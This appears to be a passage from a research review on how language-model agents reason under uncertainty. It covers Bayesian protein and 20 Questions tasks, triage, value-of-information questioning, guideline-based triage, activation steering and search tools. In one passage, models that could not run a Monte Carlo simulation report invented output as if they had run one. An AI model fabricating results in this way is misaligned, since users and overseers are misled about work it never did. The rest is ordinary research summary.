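Leverage in this fleet mostly followed the user's settings, so the agent had little room to act on the number it had calculated. A prompt could change the size of a position, but only if it specified the size. When users wrote a specific leverage into their strategy, the rank correlation between that figure and the leverage the agent used was 0.84.

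The company also tested whether dangerous trades could be detected beforehand. A small model that read the agent's context gave no useful extra warning until it reached the order itself, when it became slightly better than a set of standard measurements. By flagging the riskiest 10% of orders, it caught 71 of the 205 positions that ended in liquidation, compared with 57 for the measurements alone. Barton and colleagues conclude that checking finished orders is more promising than warning about situations before an order is written, but they call the result provisional.

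### Reasoning when the probabilities are known

Filbry and colleagues provide the best evidence on reasoning modes, because they could calculate what a perfect reasoner would believe. In their protein task, the prompt supplied every probability that a model needed to work out a protein's class. They compared the model's probabilities with the correct ones using a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

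$$\text{divergence} = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the correct probability of class $\theta$ and $q(\theta)$ is the model's. The measure is 0 when the two match, and it becomes large when the model assigns a probability near 0 to a class that is still likely. If two classes each have a correct probability of 0.5, a model that answers 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.51, while a model that answers 0.99 and 0.01 scores 1.61.

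With reasoning mode off, the models could write only the probabilities, with no intermediate steps, and their divergence grew large after a few experiments. With reasoning mode on, the three newer models' divergence stayed close to 0 however many experiments they had seen. Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as well as the ideal reasoner did, although the ideal reasoner also chose its own experiments. The models set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic. They often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer.

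The other task was 20 Questions, in which the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. No prompt could give the probability of every answer for every animal, so Filbry and colleagues took those probabilities from the model and checked whether its beliefs followed from them. Reasoning again helped every model, though less completely. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

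*Same Answer, Different Future* found the same thing with coin tosses, which models weighted almost correctly once they had written out the counts.

### Reasoning when nobody supplies the probabilities

The results were different for triage. Srirag and colleagues had six models label a patient's urgency at five points in a conversation, and compared a basic prompt with three alternatives: switching on reasoning mode, telling the model to plan its approach before solving the problem, and taking the most common of five answers. Four of the models did worse under all three alternatives. The two smallest gained slightly, Gemma 4 E4B from reasoning and Qwen 3.5 9B from planning. Under every method, labels given after the whole conversation were no better than labels given after the first four turns.

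A majority vote cancels random mistakes. It failed here because the models put most of their probability on one label, which was often wrong, so five attempts mostly repeated the same error.

Reasoning can make models more sensitive to cues in shopping decisions. Sun and colleagues measured how cues such as "this is a treat" changed a model's choice between a standard and a premium product, and they tested four Qwen 3 models with reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning did not reduce the effect of the cues in any of the four, and it significantly increased the effect in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive. The cues affected Gemma 27B about three times as much as Gemma 4B, although the two largest Qwen models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones.

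On bubbles, Ouyang and Sui cite work by Cartea and colleagues in which more reasoning effort reduced speculative trading but did not eliminate it.

Writing Bayes' rule with the model's own estimates helps to explain the difference:

$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = \ln(\text{prior odds}) + \sum_{i} \ln(\text{estimated likelihood ratio}_i)$$

Reasoning gives a model room to add up the terms. In the protein task, every term was in the prompt or followed from it, so the only difficulty was adding them. In triage, the model has to estimate how much more common a pulse of 115 is among urgent patients, and careful addition won't correct a wrong estimate. Similarly, in the gene experiments, models could match a result to the right fault when given each fault's prediction, but did much worse when they had to work out the predictions themselves.

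A shopping choice has no correct answer to calculate. A longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to consider what the cue suggests about the shopper, and the shopper may want it to do so. The result counts as a failure of reasoning only if the cue is irrelevant, which is doubtful for most of the five kinds of cue.

This explanation does not fully account for 20 Questions, where the models supplied their own probabilities and reasoning still helped them find the animal. Their estimates were probably good, though, because most facts about animals are well known. The triage scale is a published rule that the models presumably know, but applying it requires predictions that a conversation does not state, such as how many kinds of tests a patient will need. The studies also used different models, and no experiment seems to have given the same models the same medical cases with and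 without the likelihood ratios.

### Code when there is no formula

Reasoning stopped being enough when Filbry and colleagues made the protein task harder. In the hard version, each measurement depended on hidden attributes of the protein, and the attributes depended on each other. The probability of a result $y$ from experiment $\xi$ is then an average over all possible attributes $a$:

$$p(y \mid \theta, \xi) = \int p(y \mid a, \xi)\; p(a \mid \theta)\, da$$

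This integral has no exact solution, so a reasoner has to approximate it, usually by Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws many random sets of attributes for a class, calculates how likely the observed result would be under each set, and averages those likelihoods.

The models recognized this without a hint. Since they could not run a simulation, they often reported invented output as though they had run one. That output has a likelihood ratio of 1, so treating it as data is an extreme form of overweighting.

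Filbry and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a Python environment. It wrote a working simulation, its divergence fell almost to 0, and it identified proteins as well as the ideal reasoner. Reasoning mode was on in both conditions and only the tool changed, so this is one of the cleanest tests of what a tool adds. It covers one model, 40 runs and one problem, and the prompt describes every distribution.

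Filbry and colleagues question the common practice of keeping probability calculations outside the model. The modern reasoning models they tested, left to update their own beliefs, found animals about as often as BED-LLM, a system that does much of the calculation outside the model. Filbry and colleagues still recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs, because models contradict themselves across separate conversations.

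### A rule for when to ask

Better beliefs do not settle when to stop gathering evidence. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned Ronald Howard's rule into a procedure for an agent that can question a user before acting. At each turn, the agent does the following:

1. It lists the possible states of the world $\theta$, such as the diseases a patient might have, and gives each a probability $b(\theta)$.
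2. It calculates the value of acting now, $V(b)$, which is the expected payoff of its best available action.
3. For each of a small set of candidate questions, it predicts how likely each answer is.
4. For each answer $y$, it re-estimates its probabilities as if it had received that answer, which gives a new belief $b_y$, and calculates the value of acting on it.
5. It averages those values, subtracts the value of acting now, and subtracts the cost $c$ of asking.

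$$\text{net value}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and repeats the process with the answer. Otherwise it acts. The loop also ends when the agent reaches a limit on the number of questions. The agent gets every probability from the language model and uses ordinary arithmetic to make the decision.

The rule takes account of the stakes. Dong and colleagues set the reward at 1 for identifying one of 100 animals and 10 for diagnosing one of 15 diseases, and in one comparison subtracted 0.05 for each question. Suppose a question would raise the agent's average chance of being right from 0.50 to 0.54. The expected reward would rise by 0.04 in the animal game, which is less than the 0.05 deduction, so the agent should guess. It would rise by 0.40 in the medical game, so the agent should ask. A rule that stops at 60%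 confidence would have the agent ask in both games.

They compared the rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and using confidence thresholds. They tuned the last two for each price. The table shows total reward on the combined animal and medical tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Reward of that alternative | Reward of the value-of-information rule |
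|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

Across all tests, which also used GPT-4.1 and added flight booking and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Simply telling the model to ask when necessary gave inconsistent and mostly worse results. The rule has a practical advantage because developers can rarely tune a threshold for every price.

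The bottom row shows that at a price of 0.20, the agent did worse than if it had asked nothing. An agent with correct beliefs can never lose on average by following this rule, because it can always act at once, so this agent must have overestimated what its questions were worth. The rule looks only one question ahead, but that would normally make an agent ask too few questions.

Overreaction to evidence could produce this loss. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two animals and can ask a question whose answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The answer would raise its chance of guessing right to 0.60, so the question is worth 0.10. If the agent expects to treat the ratio as 6, it predicts a chance of 0.86 and values the question at 0.36. If asking takes 0.20 off its payoff, it will ask when it should not. The misread news story in the venture example had the opposite effect, because overweighting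 evidence that has already arrived makes further evidence look unnecessary. A formula for the value of information will repeat both mistakes if it uses the agent's distorted probabilities.

Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where the payoff was ten times as large. The method also accounts for the user's effort but not for the extra model calls needed to simulate answers.

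### Rules in place of judgment

A more drastic remedy is to stop the model from weighing the evidence itself. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for telephone triage that follows the commercial guidelines many nurses use. Each guideline lists yes-or-no questions, from the most urgent outcome to the least. The system picks one of 314 guidelines, and the model answers each question from the nurse's notes. The first "yes" from the top decides the advice, so if a note mentions black vomit, it does not matter how mild the rest sounds.

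They tested GPT-5.2 on 566 written cases with 14 possible outcomes, from calling an ambulance to home care.

| Method | Correct | Advice too urgent | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Model with the guideline's text in the prompt | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Model answers the questions, rule decides | 95% | 2% | 4% |

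Most of the improvement came from giving the model the text of the right guideline, and the fixed rule added five points. This fits the explanation that reasoning fails in triage because the model doesn't know how much each finding should matter, which guidelines written by experts specify. On 50 of the cases, the complete system got 98% right and five expert nurses got 94%.

These figures almost certainly overstate how well the system would do in practice. The guidelines' publisher wrote each case to test one question in one guideline, and Janiszewski and colleagues work for the publisher's software partner. On two outside sets of cases, the system got only 41% and 58% right. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked detail and that a nurse would have had to ask for more information.

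The system could not ask questions, and it treats anything the notes omit as absent, so it counts a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. The main complaint also keeps some of its influence, because it largely determines which guideline the system chooses. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can ask questions.

Fixed rules might also have helped the futures traders. In 43% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favor within a day, yet about half of those positions closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues estimate that preset orders, which close a position after a given gain or loss, would have added 0.39 percentage points per position. Their simulation filled every order at the current price, so the gain in real trading would probably be smaller.

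### Changing the activations

Huang and colleagues also tried to remove biases from inside two of their models, without changing the prompt's request. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. One pair described how vivid and recent events come to mind easily, and then either endorsed that ease as a guide to frequency or warned against it. The average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of prompt gives a direction $v$. While the model answers a question, the researchers subtract a multiple of that direction from its activations $h$ at one layer:

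$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

They tried 31 strengths $\alpha$ at three layers in each model, on 100 questions per group of biases. The best settings lowered a bias score by 26% to 32%, with similar results for judgment errors, order effects, stereotypes and position effects in surveys. Choosing the best of 93 settings on so few questions tends to overstate the effect.

On 25 tests of general ability, the method lowered Llama's score by less than one percentage point. It lowered Qwen's by 19 points with the setting for judgment biases and by 10.8 with the setting for order effects, the two groups closest to overweighting prominent evidence.

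In a control experiment, random directions also reduced the bias score, and the learned directions beat them by only 1.6%. A direction learned from one group of biases worked about as well on the others. If almost any direction reduces the measured bias, the method may be disrupting the pattern that the test detects instead of correcting how the model weighs evidence. Luo, Pan and colleagues' approach in their simulated shop has firmer support because it raised the agent's reward as well as changing its choices.

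### When the tool decides what is prominent

An agent that runs a simulation with code gets a number that completes a calculation and that it can use as is. A web search gives the agent more text to weigh, so searching can add to the difficulty it is meant to solve.

The comparisons that vary access to evidence fit this distinction. With Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the ideal answer. News made Lu and Zhang's small Qwen model much worse. Web search raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the phone triage cases from 47% to 50%, but lowered it from 42% to 38% on a subset of 50 cases. It also made the advice less stable. When Janiszewski and colleagues ran the 50 cases ten times, using five broader levels of urgency, the model changed its answer at least once in 26% of cases with search and 20% without. The web condition included an instruction to search before answering, so it is not quite a test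 of the tool alone.

Search tools improved forecasting in all eight of the 2026 models that Wang, Wang and Deng tested. The same tool can therefore give one model better evidence and another more distractions.

Adding a search tool can introduce a bias by giving some evidence a salience it did not have before. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* found that the order of results swayed models far more when they searched than when they received all the evidence at once.

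The futures fleet shows the same effect with a known cause. Purchases dropped after the third-ranked contract, where the displayed list ended. Barton and colleagues call this drop the one clean causal result in their record and attribute it to a choice about display.

Developers can also use the placement of information to help an agent. When Barton and colleagues moved a sentence about trading fees to the top of the prompt, agents mentioned the fee far more often. A list that showed each contract's volatility beside its gain might similarly increase their attention to risk. Lengthening the list would be less useful, since if a platform displayed four gainers, the drop in purchases would presumably move from the fourth rank to the fifth.
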